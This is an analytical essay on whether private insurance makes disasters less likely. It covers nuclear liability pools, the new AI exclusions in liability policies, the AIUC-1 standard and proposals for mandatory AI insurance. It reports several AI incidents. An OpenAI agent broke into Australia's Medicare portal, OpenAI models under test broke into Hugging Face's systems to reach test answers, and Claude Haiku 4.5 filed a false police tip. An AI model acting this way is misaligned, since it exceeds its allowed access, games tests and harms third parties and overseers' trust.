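Trout also thinks insurers are better than most firms at taking rare disasters seriously. People often treat a very small chance as zero, and founders and managers tend to be overconfident. Insurers estimate such chances for a living, and the ones that survive have learned to charge more when they are unsure. Regulators also test whether insurers could pay for a very bad year. European rules require enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the year, so an insurer should fail only about once in 200 years.

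By contrast, he expects insurance to add little safety where losses are small and frequent, especially when a product injures the people who buy it. Companies already have reasons to prevent those accidents, because they see them often and may lose customers over them.

His best evidence that insurers understand rare disasters is a 1981 study of nuclear insurance premiums. The premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 study of what had happened at reactors found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

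But their prices are a poor guide to the true odds. Today's average premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover would break even if a site suffered a full loss about once in 450 years. At that rate, the more than 4,000 reactor-years that American reactors have run since Three Mile Island would have produced about nine such losses, but there have been none. Premiums also pay for staff, profit and a margin for uncertainty, and ANI refunds part of them when claims are low. When insurers don't know the odds, charging too much is a sensible way to stay solvent.

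The average leak in the study of Michigan's fuel tanks cost $125,000 to clean up. Trout also cites that study as a case of insurance reducing catastrophic pollution, though he defines a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 million. The best evidence that insurers prevent accidents therefore comes from frequent losses that they could trace to a customer, which their critics expect them to be good at preventing.

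Fear of ruin also does not always lead to prevention. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther, in *Managing Catastrophe Risk*, modelled an insurer with 10,000 homes in a city like Miami. Spending $3,000 to strengthen each house would have cut the insurer's worst-case loss from $169 million to $102 million, and its chance of insolvency from 1.7% to 1%. Yet few insurers rewarded such work. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther partly blame state rules that kept premiums from reflecting risk. Trout could fairly reply that these insurers had thousands of small customers, but that would limit his argument to industries with few customers.

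The capital rules have a similar limit. An insurer that only has to survive a 1-in-200 year doesn't have to prepare for a 1-in-1,000-year disaster. The rules also don't help with a danger that nobody has put in the model, like the September 11 attacks.

Trout also acknowledges that governments had to press insurers to cover terrorism and nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* dates the first nuclear pools to before the Price-Anderson Act, so some insurers were willing to sell cover before they had to. But they and the power companies had made clear that the government would have to back them.

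Trout's argument is convincing for an insurer that has a lot at stake in a few customers and cannot easily leave. Such insurers are rare unless a government creates the conditions for them. Trout recognizes this and wants lawmakers to create those conditions for AI developers. He has also written that mandatory insurance is "not a substitute for regulation" (Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). The nuclear record supports him on both points.

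### Reactors without a track record

The small modular reactors that companies want to build partly in factories are a new test of these arrangements. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026) reports that the insurance rules were designed for large conventional plants and that private insurers have limited capacity. ANI's engineers evaluate new designs and sites before insuring them, so they can raise problems while changes are still cheap. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with an ANI engineering director by the large insurance broker WTW, presents this work as helping to decide whether projects go ahead.

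Insurers' judgement may matter more if the government loosens its rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules, following an executive order to encourage new nuclear power. An insurer could keep its standards stricter than the government's. But with at most $500 million at stake per site, it has much less reason than the public to insist on precautions against the worst accidents.

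Foreign investors are not sure that American law would protect them either. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help pay for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama as part of a $40 billion project. By July, the two governments were stuck over whether Japanese lenders could be liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had given only verbal assurance that the lenders would not be liable, and putting it into law could take months or years.

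## Is the neglect a fault of insurance, of liability law or of relying on markets?

Private insurers would pay about 1% of the cost of a $50 billion nuclear accident, and they paid nothing for the harm from lead in petrol fumes. Critics disagree about why insurers neglect so much harm. Some blame the courts, which decide what liability insurers must pay. Others think insurers profit from danger, or object to private companies setting public rules. Still others blame governments for leaving the work to insurers. The disagreement matters because a new right to sue, for example, would fix only the first of these problems.

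### Do insurers only follow the courts?

A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so it has a reason to prevent only the harms for which courts award damages. Trout, who favours regulation by insurance, accepts this limit. His example is the decline of American newsrooms. Changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms all contributed, and many of the people who lost out barely noticed. Nobody knows whom to sue or for what, so an insurer has no liability to price.

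On this view, making companies liable for more harms would lead insurers to attend to more risks, and sometimes it has. Insurers rewarded employers for guarding machines once workers' compensation made them pay for injuries. They sold far more cyber cover once data breach laws let customers know whom to blame. But when the Superfund law made companies pay for old waste sites, insurers excluded pollution. Wider liability seems to get insurers involved only when they can estimate the new cost and cannot easily exclude it.

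Courts and lawyers also respond to whether a defendant is insured. Talesh (2015), in *Insurance and the Law*, describes how American law has tended to extend liability to people and firms likely to have cover. Lawyers take cases partly based on whether the defendant can pay, so an exclusion can keep a harm out of court. If a small plant has few assets and no pollution cover, residents whose wells it contaminates with solvent may not find a lawyer.

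An insurer that has paid its customer can usually sue whoever caused the loss, as Californian home insurers did after the PG&E fires. Ben-Shahar and Logue suggest that such claims could replace class actions where each victim has lost too little to sue, an idea Sharkey highlights. If an insurer covered a fifth of the 50,000 residents in the smoke example and paid each of them $40, it would have a $400,000 case against the factory. But home policies usually have deductibles far above $40, so the insurer would pay nothing and have nothing to recover.

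Higher damages also do little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the firm anyway. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article on AI developers, therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. One way to use them would be to charge a firm, after a small accident, for the disaster that the same conduct might have caused. Disaster C in the earlier example had an expected cost of $20 million a year, and the firm was worth $1 billion. If small accidents exposed the danger once in 20 years, each would need to cost the firm $400 million in punitive damages, which it could pay, but if they came once in a century, each would need to cost $2 billion, which it could not. Insurance could also weaken the deterrent. Many states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, but Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* reports that insurers often get around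 the ban with clauses about where a dispute will be heard or which state's law applies.

Liability law cannot explain why home insurers offer only tiny discounts for safer houses, because they pay for storm and wildfire damage without any lawsuit. Liability also gives people little reason to pay for research that benefits everybody, as an advocate of AI liability concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

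### Do insurers gain from danger?

Avraham and Porat offer a darker explanation. Each insurer wants fewer claims from its own customers this year, but insurers as a group need people to go on having accidents, because nobody would buy fire insurance in a world without fires. Insurers would therefore prefer somewhat more risk than is good for society. Avraham and Porat acknowledge that extreme losses striking many customers at once threaten insurers too, and that if driving became too dangerous, people would stop driving and stop buying cover. They also accept that mutual insurers are keener on prevention.

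Suppose ten insurers each pay $1 billion a year in claims and charge 10% more than that, so each earns $100 million, ignoring other costs. Someone discovers a precaution that cuts claims by a fifth. Once every insurer requires it and competition has lowered premiums, each pays $800 million, charges $880 million and earns $80 million. The discovery has reduced the industry's profit by $200 million a year.

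But an insurer that adopts the precaution first, while its premiums stay the same, gains $200 million a year until its rivals catch up. After a one-year lead, ten years of lower profits would cancel the gain. An insurer that held back would lose the $20 million a year anyway if a rival made the discovery. Competition therefore gives an insurer good reason to adopt the precaution when the lead is long. If rivals can copy the precaution within a month, the lead is worth only about $17 million, less than one year's lost profit.

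Avraham and Porat answer that insurers can protect their common interest through politics. Since 1945, American insurers have been largely exempt from federal antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. In the late twentieth century, the NAIC, the state regulators' association, got about half its budget from fees that insurers paid. A study of 271 state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018 found that 38% later worked in the industry, and that they had been less strict as regulators than the others.

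In Abraham and Schwarcz's explanation, an insurer that would like fewer accidents will still neglect prevention if contracts are short and rivals can copy its safety research. Such an insurer cannot recover the cost of prevention, so it should welcome laws that make everyone take precautions, whereas an insurer that profits from danger should oppose them.

Insurers lobbied for stricter building codes and compulsory airbags, which supports Abraham and Schwarcz. Avraham and Porat reply that car insurers gave seat belts only lukewarm support. They say insurers usually wrote off a car once its airbags had inflated, and preferred predictable claims for wrecked cars to unpredictable claims for injuries. This suggests that insurers chose between two safety devices out of self-interest, but hardly that they wanted more injuries.

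Their example of driverless cars fits their theory better. Forecasts suggested that these cars would cut fatal crashes by 90% and shrink insurers' largest line of business by 60% by 2050. When General Motors asked the federal regulator in 2018 to allow fully autonomous cars, insurers called for more rules and more data, and some wanted the request refused. But a careful safety body might have asked for the same things.

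The most worrying evidence comes from Texas, which in 2003 capped the damages that victims of medical malpractice could claim for pain and similar harms. Insurers have often lobbied for such caps. Hospitals then made more avoidable errors, yet insurers gained, as the ratio of malpractice premiums to payouts rose from 4.4 to 24.9. But the immediate savings gave insurers reason enough to want the cap, and Trout cites a study of limits on lawsuits from the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign that insurers' lobbying had much influence.

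Avraham and Porat leave open whether insurers raise risks on purpose. Their evidence shows only that insurers will accept more danger when it saves them money. Avraham and Porat want Congress to repeal insurers' antitrust exemption, as it did for health insurers in 2021. Repeal would make collusion harder, but it might also make it harder for insurers to share the claims data that their knowledge of accidents depends on. The 2021 law already puts practical limits on sharing sensitive data.

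### Who answers to the people at risk?

Even if insurers prevented every loss they pay for, they would be making rules for people who did not choose them. The sociologist Carol Heimer, who had studied how property insurers control moral hazard, titled her chapter in *Embracing Risk* (Baker and Simon, 2001) "Insuring More, Ensuring Less". The title fits the Triangle factory, whose owners had bought plenty of fire insurance that made its workers no safer.

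In *Insurance as Governance*, Barry, Doyle and Ericson studied the Canadian insurance industry and concluded that insurers exercise much the same kind of power as governments. As Talesh summarizes their account, insurance protects people only against the loss of capital that a harmful event may cause, not against the event itself. This helps to explain why the owners could insure their blouses against fire, while the fire insurers owed nothing for the deaths of the women who sewed them.

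Insurers also decide whom not to cover. Talesh points out that home insurers apply their own criteria, so they can stop someone from getting a mortgage that the bank would have granted. The life insurers who turned asbestos workers away in 1918 left them uninsured and still exposed to the dust. In 2026, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* described insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal".

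*Four Conceptions of Insurance* (Abraham, 2013) discusses the idea that an insurer acts as a substitute for government. On this view, an insurer might abuse its power for its own ends, or favour most of its policyholders at the expense of a few, and courts might protect policyholders much as they protect citizens. Policyholders have little control over the terms, because they usually receive the policy weeks or months after buying it, and most property insurers use the same standard forms, which leaves little to compare except the price. But Abraham warns that calling insurers governments does not settle what the law should demand of them.

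Defenders of insurers reply that a customer can leave an insurer more easily than a citizen can leave a country. The Cato Institute article by Ben-Shahar and Logue adds that officials are not paid for performance. This is a fair answer for policyholders who have several insurers to choose from. It does not help the factory's neighbours, who breathe the smoke but did not buy the policy and so cannot move it to another insurer.

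### Does uninsurable mean dangerous?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that the gravest risks of modern industry are those that private insurers refuse to cover. When insurers decline to risk their own money on a reactor that engineers call safe, they show that they doubt that it is safe. Beck later wrote that terrorists replace chance with deliberate attacks on a society's weak points. This is a problem for insurers because their statistics depend on chance.

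Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that insurers' behaviour contradicted much of this. Insurers do cover deeply uncertain risks, which can bring windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses. Ericson and Doyle were not wholly reassured, because insurers' changing views of such risks also cause sudden shortages of cover and exclude some people. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, adds that companies were finding new ways to finance catastrophes, including selling the risk to investors. Bougen later complained that the argument over terrorism had largely ignored legislators. Congress led American insurers to resume covering terrorism.

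Beck was right that insurers' reluctance to cover a risk is a useful warning, as it was with nuclear power. But private insurers cover the first part of the losses from a nuclear accident. A risk can be insurable up to a point and uninsurable beyond it, so asking whether insurers cover it is too crude a test.

The test also misses serious dangers that do not deter insurers. Car insurers kept covering cars that burned leaded petrol, and liability insurers covered asbestos companies for decades. An insurer's willingness to sell a policy shows only that the insurer expects to pay out less than it collects, and the insurer may be wrong about that.

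### Do governments wait too long for insurers?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that trust in insurers can delay public rules. They say American regulators took so long to require reports of cyberattacks because they assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would collect the data. The Department of Homeland Security's meeting in 2012 suggests that officials did hope for this.

But the government has been slow even when it was not waiting for insurers. The rules under the 2022 reporting law were still unfinished in November 2026. Misplaced trust probably explains some of the delay before 2022, but ordinary slowness and companies' wish for secrecy must explain much of it too.

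Trout takes the worry seriously but thinks private rules can also help public ones. The threat of government action can keep private standards strict, and insurers can test a measure before the law requires it, as they did with airbags. City governments also adopted the fire insurers' electrical code. But governments can copy harmful rules too, as when building codes adopted the standard that made asbestos hard to avoid.

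Sometimes neither lawmakers nor insurers step in. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive while insurers were also retreating from AI cover.

### What can a regulator do that an insurer cannot?

Public regulators share many of insurers' failings. They also reacted to disasters, such as the Triangle fire and Three Mile Island, and were slower than life insurers to act on asbestos. Neither governments nor insurers foresaw months of pandemic lockdowns. Avraham and Porat, who are critical of insurers, also complain that industries capture their regulators and that agencies update rules too slowly. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would find it as hard as insurers to decide which AI safeguards to require.

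A regulator's main advantage is that it can act without a claimant. An agency can add up 50,000 losses of $40 and order the factory to buy the $60,000 equipment that would contain the smoke. It can also limit workplace dust without knowing which workers the dust has made ill. An insurer that pays only proven claims has no financial reason to act in either case.

Regulators can also compel reports, while an insurer can question only its own customers, who may prefer a rival that asks for less. Michigan's private insurers benefited from federal rules that required every tank owner to look for leaks and report them. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome a 2025 California law for similar reasons. It requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, and this data could help insurers as well as officials. They accept that the law gives up much of the threat of punishment by capping the penalty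 at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

Finally, a government can forbid an activity, whereas an insurer's refusal stops only those who cannot operate without cover, and another insurer may accept them. The NRC can shut down a reactor whatever its insurers think. But this power helps only if officials use it and courts uphold it. A court overturned most of the 1989 ban on asbestos, for example.

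## Which AI harms do insurers cover, and which do they exclude?

In 2026, more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from upcoming policies, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. A few specialists have begun to sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Most of the AI risk that insurers carry falls under older policies that do not mention AI.

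### Paying for AI without pricing it

A general liability policy pays for injuries and damage that the policyholder causes, whatever tools it used, unless an exclusion applies. It can therefore cover harm caused by AI without mentioning AI, which insurers and lawyers call "silent" cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch before anyone noticed. The manufacturer might then face thousands of identical claims. A silent policy would probably pay them, although the insurer had charged nothing for the camera's risk and may not have known about it.

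The vast majority of the risk from AI agents, systems that act with little or no human supervision, also sits in silent cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The specialist insurer AIUC, which led that report, has an interest in this claim because it sells explicit cover for agents. But Lloyd's underwriters themselves said in a 2025 survey that they collected little data on whether and how their customers used AI. Nearly half still thought that their customers managed its risks adequately.

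An insurer with silent cover has a financial reason to prevent AI accidents, but it cannot act on a danger it has not asked about. Asbestos insurers were in the same position in 1955. But AI claims are arriving much faster than asbestos claims did, so insurers have noticed this danger within a few years.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three forms, two of which remove coverage for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and false arrest.

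| ISO form | Bodily injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08, for products sold and work completed | Excluded | Not part of this cover |

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish contains no nuts. A policy with CG 40 48 could still pay for the customer's injury, but one with CG 40 47 would not.

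The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A camera that only accepts or rejects parts does not generate anything in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could argue that each decision is a response. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, proposed a much broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover because the person suing wrongly alleged that AI was involved.

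Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the other insurers that have filed for exclusions. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. That figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, because approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't oblige it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. But a defence lawyer told Jergler that insurers would probably start using the exclusions soon, and Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

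Another widely used statistic makes cover look scarcer than it is. In 2025, the Geneva Association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. But firms don't expect an employment policy to pay for a stolen database, and even if exactly one kind of policy fully covered each risk, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions.

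Insurers are reacting mainly to lawsuits. Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. The amounts at stake range from the C$812 that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is too wide a range for an insurer to work out a sensible average.

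These exclusions may do little to stop businesses from using AI. A contractor whose policy excludes AI still has a policy to show its clients, so it can keep using AI and bear the losses itself. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to ask how the contractor uses AI. CSIS warns that many businesses will treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden, but that is too strong for these exclusions.

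### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Suppose the target for a lender's mortgage-screening tool is an error rate of at most 2%, but the tool misjudges 5% of 10,000 applications. If the policy pays $4,000 for each of the 300 extra errors, the insurer owes $1.2 million. The insurer therefore has good reason to test the tool before setting a price, and Munich Re did evaluate a mortgage-screening tool that it insures.

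This cover is based on accuracy as the contract defines it. The same tool could meet its 2% target while turning down many sound applicants from one neighbourhood, and the insurer would owe nothing.

Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo, which started selling in January 2026, offers claims-made cover for companies sued over their use of generative AI. It also collects data on AI lawsuits, which help it price its cover but leave out harms that nobody sues over.

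Insurers find it easier to check a company that controls its own AI than one that uses another company's. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, much as cyber insurers ask about passwords and backups, and its questionnaire has the same weaknesses as theirs.

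### What AIUC-1 checks

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) goes further than a questionnaire. It insures customers, including the AI voice company ElevenLabs, for up to $50 million, and it has developed a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. An outside auditor certifies an agent against the standard, and the agent needs new technical tests every three months, which suits a technology that can change a lot during a one-year policy.

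| Part of AIUC-1 | Examples of what it covers | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data, or of one customer's secrets to another | Customers and their users |
| Security | Outsiders tricking the agent, or the agent acting without permission | Customers and their users |
| Safety | Harmful or off-topic answers | Users |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unsafe use of tools | Customers and their users |
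| Accountability | Records of the agent's actions, plans for failures, named staff in charge | Anyone who needs to trace a failure |
| Society | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | The public |

Most of these checks concern losses that can be traced to whoever caused them. When an agent leaks a customer's files, for example, the victim is known and has a contract, and the agent's records help show what happened. Insurers have the most reason to prevent this kind of harm, and the checks are well chosen for it.

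AIUC deserves some credit for including the part on society, which goes beyond what a $50 million limit would justify. But its demands are lighter. The standard calls for outside testing for invented facts and harmful answers, while a company can meet the requirements on weapons by documenting guardrails, which may be the model developer's own. None of the six parts covers harms that build up slowly across many users, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for companionship. There have also been too few claims to tell whether certified agents cause less harm than others.

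Specialist cover may also exclude losses caused by a fault in a widely used model. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now. This is prudent, but insurers would then have little at stake in the model itself, even though they would check how a customer set up its agent.

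### How much cover do the developers have?

The developers of those models have little insurance for their size. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

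Anthropic could afford the difference, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than ten times the settlement. A company of that size can pay the judgments in ordinary lawsuits, so it has reason to prevent such suits even without an insurer.

The company is less confident about insurance for disasters. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. The filing warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has also said that the industry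 does not yet have enough capacity for the developers of leading models.

In its amended filing in November, Anthropic said it had reached its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. An insurer that prices a year's cover on today's models may therefore be insuring quite different ones before the year ends. Insurers also cannot easily examine the most capable models, because developers restrict access to some of them.

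OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Unless a captive passes risk to outside reinsurers, the developer still bears the whole loss, and no independent underwriter has money at stake in the developer's safety.

Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a firm pays $20,000 a year and a model error costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The firm bears the rest of the loss, and its own insurer may have just excluded AI. The large developers do, however, protect customers against copyright claims.

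### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

Three events in 2026 show how the path from injury to insurance payment differs among AI harms. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters and companions, declared bankruptcy on 12 October. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's article *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

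These harms pass the early steps easily, because the families know whom to sue and stored conversations record what the chatbot wrote. The hardest step is establishing a legal right to compensation, because the company can dispute that its chatbot caused a suicide. Coverage also depends on the date of death. The best-known case concerns a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024, before ISO's exclusions existed. An occurrence policy from that year might still pay, while a policy with CG 40 47 would not pay for a similar death today.

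The policy limit then caps what the insurer pays the families. Suppose ten families are each owed $5 million, and the company has a $10 million policy in which legal costs count towards the limit. If legal costs come to $4 million, $6 million is left for $50 million of claims. The families must share the company's other assets with its other creditors. A start-up that looks able to pay for the harm it causes can be unable to pay by the time a court decides what it owes. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of the $1 billion that the whole company was once worth.

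An insurer would learn a lot from these cases, including how Character.AI checked ages and how its chatbots answered users in distress. It could use that information to question other companion app companies, or it could exclude them from coverage, which costs less. It would also learn this too late to change Character.AI's own premiums. Character.AI says the service will keep running and the accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer.

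### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The culprit is known, but there may be little to claim. If an agent opened a patient's record but didn't copy or publish it, the patient would struggle to prove a loss. The government could ask for the cost of its investigation, but a company as large as OpenAI usually pays the first several million dollars of any loss itself, in which case the insurer would pay nothing.

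It is also unclear which policy would apply to a larger loss. Insurers designed cyber policies for attacks by outsiders. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) discusses whether a cyber policy would pay when a company's own agent breaks into someone else's system. A policy may cover the acts of a "user" but define a user as an employee or contractor, which an agent is not.

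Even a victim with a serious grievance may not have a claim that an insurer would pay. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test answers. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. The two companies had no contract, and OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS described the dispute.

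An insurer could still learn from the Medicare breach without paying for it, because liability insurers often ask customers to report incidents that might lead to claims. But OpenAI would have to report the breach promptly, and the Australian government didn't hear about it for about three months.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, but nobody had a loss worth suing over. Without a claim, an insurer would pay nothing and have no record of the case.

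The same mistake could have been serious if detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man, who might then have sued for defamation or false arrest. Both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 exclude that category of claim, so a general liability insurer using either form would also have had no financial stake in this worse outcome.

Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, as the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island. Anthropic responded to the tip and similar incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company's own review led to this precaution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pool their records of AI incidents, but claims records alone would omit this incident.

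### Priced, excluded and never claimed

Sorting AI harms by what insurers do about them gives four groups, because silent cover needs one of its own.

| Group | Examples | Insurer's reason to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Priced | A tool misses its agreed accuracy; an insured agent leaks a client's files | Strong, up to limits of $25 million to $50 million |
| Paid but not priced | A defective batch passed by an AI camera, under an older policy | Real, but only once the insurer knows of the danger |
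| Excluded | Defamation by a chatbot, under the new forms; in some policies, the failure of a model that many customers share | None |
| Never claimed | The false tip; small losses from bad advice; dependence on a companion app | None |

A catastrophe would fall partly in the first group but mostly in the third, because insurers would pay only up to their limits. Harms can also move between groups. The new exclusions are taking many out of the second, and specialist insurers are moving some of those into the first, as happened with cyberattacks.

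Better policy wording affects the last group of harms least, because those harms don't lead to claims. The Air Canada case is famous partly because a passenger went to a tribunal over C$812. If the chatbot had given the same wrong advice to a thousand other passengers who didn't pursue it, they would have lost C$812,000 in total, and no insurer would have had a record of it.

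## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers reduce catastrophic risk?

The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly obtained would pay for only a small part of a serious disaster, and firms without the assets to pay for the rest have little reason to buy more. A law could require them to, and Trout thinks it could make AI safer if it were designed well.

### A broad law or a narrow one

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
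|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and many businesses that build on or use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Which harms | All kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of a power grid |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Whatever insurers choose | None for the named catastrophes |
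| Who may sell the cover | Anyone, including an insurer the developer owns | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength that the developer does not own |

Under the broad law, Trout expects surplus lines insurers to compete for many customers without studying any of them closely. These insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own. Forbidding the exclusions would help only a little, because catastrophe would be one of many risks covered by a policy with a low limit. Someone in the insurance industry told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophic risk, and at worst assign it to an employee who was already busy.

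The narrow law puts enough money at stake to make an insurer study how a disaster could happen. But a $2 billion policy would pay only 2% of the $100 billion in direct damage from the AI catastrophe that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes. The insurer would want to prevent that disaster as much as the public does only if it feared ruin enough to count its expected loss fifty times over. Trout thinks that safety work stops growing once the insurer's possible loss is large enough, so the limit need not match the worst case. He does not say how large that loss must be.

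### Who would sell $2 billion of cover?

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few surplus lines companies might cover a developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects private supply to fail much above $500 million. These are impressions from unnamed people, though OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage is consistent with them.

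A law that required $2 billion of coverage could therefore halt AI development because no insurer would sell it, which Trout wants to avoid. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join, if they don't. The association would charge more than a mutual and probably spend less on prevention. Dattani (2026) also proposes a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would review members' incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani and Trout work for the same AI insurer.

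A mutual would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If five members shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. But if each member paid 6% to 10% of the limit a year, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion annually. It would need two to three years or more to save enough for one full claim, and longer if it charged less, as Trout expects. Until then it would need reinsurance, or a promise from members to pay after a disaster, as reactor owners must.

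A promise to help pay for one another's disasters is riskier for AI developers than for reactor owners. Reactor owners could still sell electricity after Three Mile Island, but an AI disaster might scare off every developer's investors just when the other developers had to pay. AI developers also compete for the same customers more directly than power companies did in 1979, so they may be less willing to let one another's engineers into their facilities.

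### Could an insurer recognise a dangerous developer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know which safety measures to demand from AI developers. They accept that insurers could learn to price crashes of driverless cars, which are visible and may become frequent enough to study. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes, and they may not learn that AI played a part in a loss. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may see only the malware. Few insurers employ people who can examine an advanced model, and experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits, openness and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards, which would reduce lawsuits more than they reduce harm.

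In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a running model and see what it does. Insurers can also refuse to cover developers that lack basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do.

Trout argues that insurance premiums can discourage developers from expanding even when insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. If an insurer charges both according to their size, neither can lower its premium by taking more care, but each pays more as it expands. A developer that would otherwise ignore a distant disaster therefore has to pay something towards it now. Trout thinks this matters because competition pushes developers to release models faster and more widely than is good for society.

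The logic is sound, but the premiums would be small compared with revenue. If the premium were 10% of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for the first half of 2026. A premium that rose in step with revenue would work like a 0.6% sales tax, which would hardly slow a company growing that fast. Revenue is also a poor measure of the danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still being tested, so a premium based on sales would not have reflected the risk they posed.

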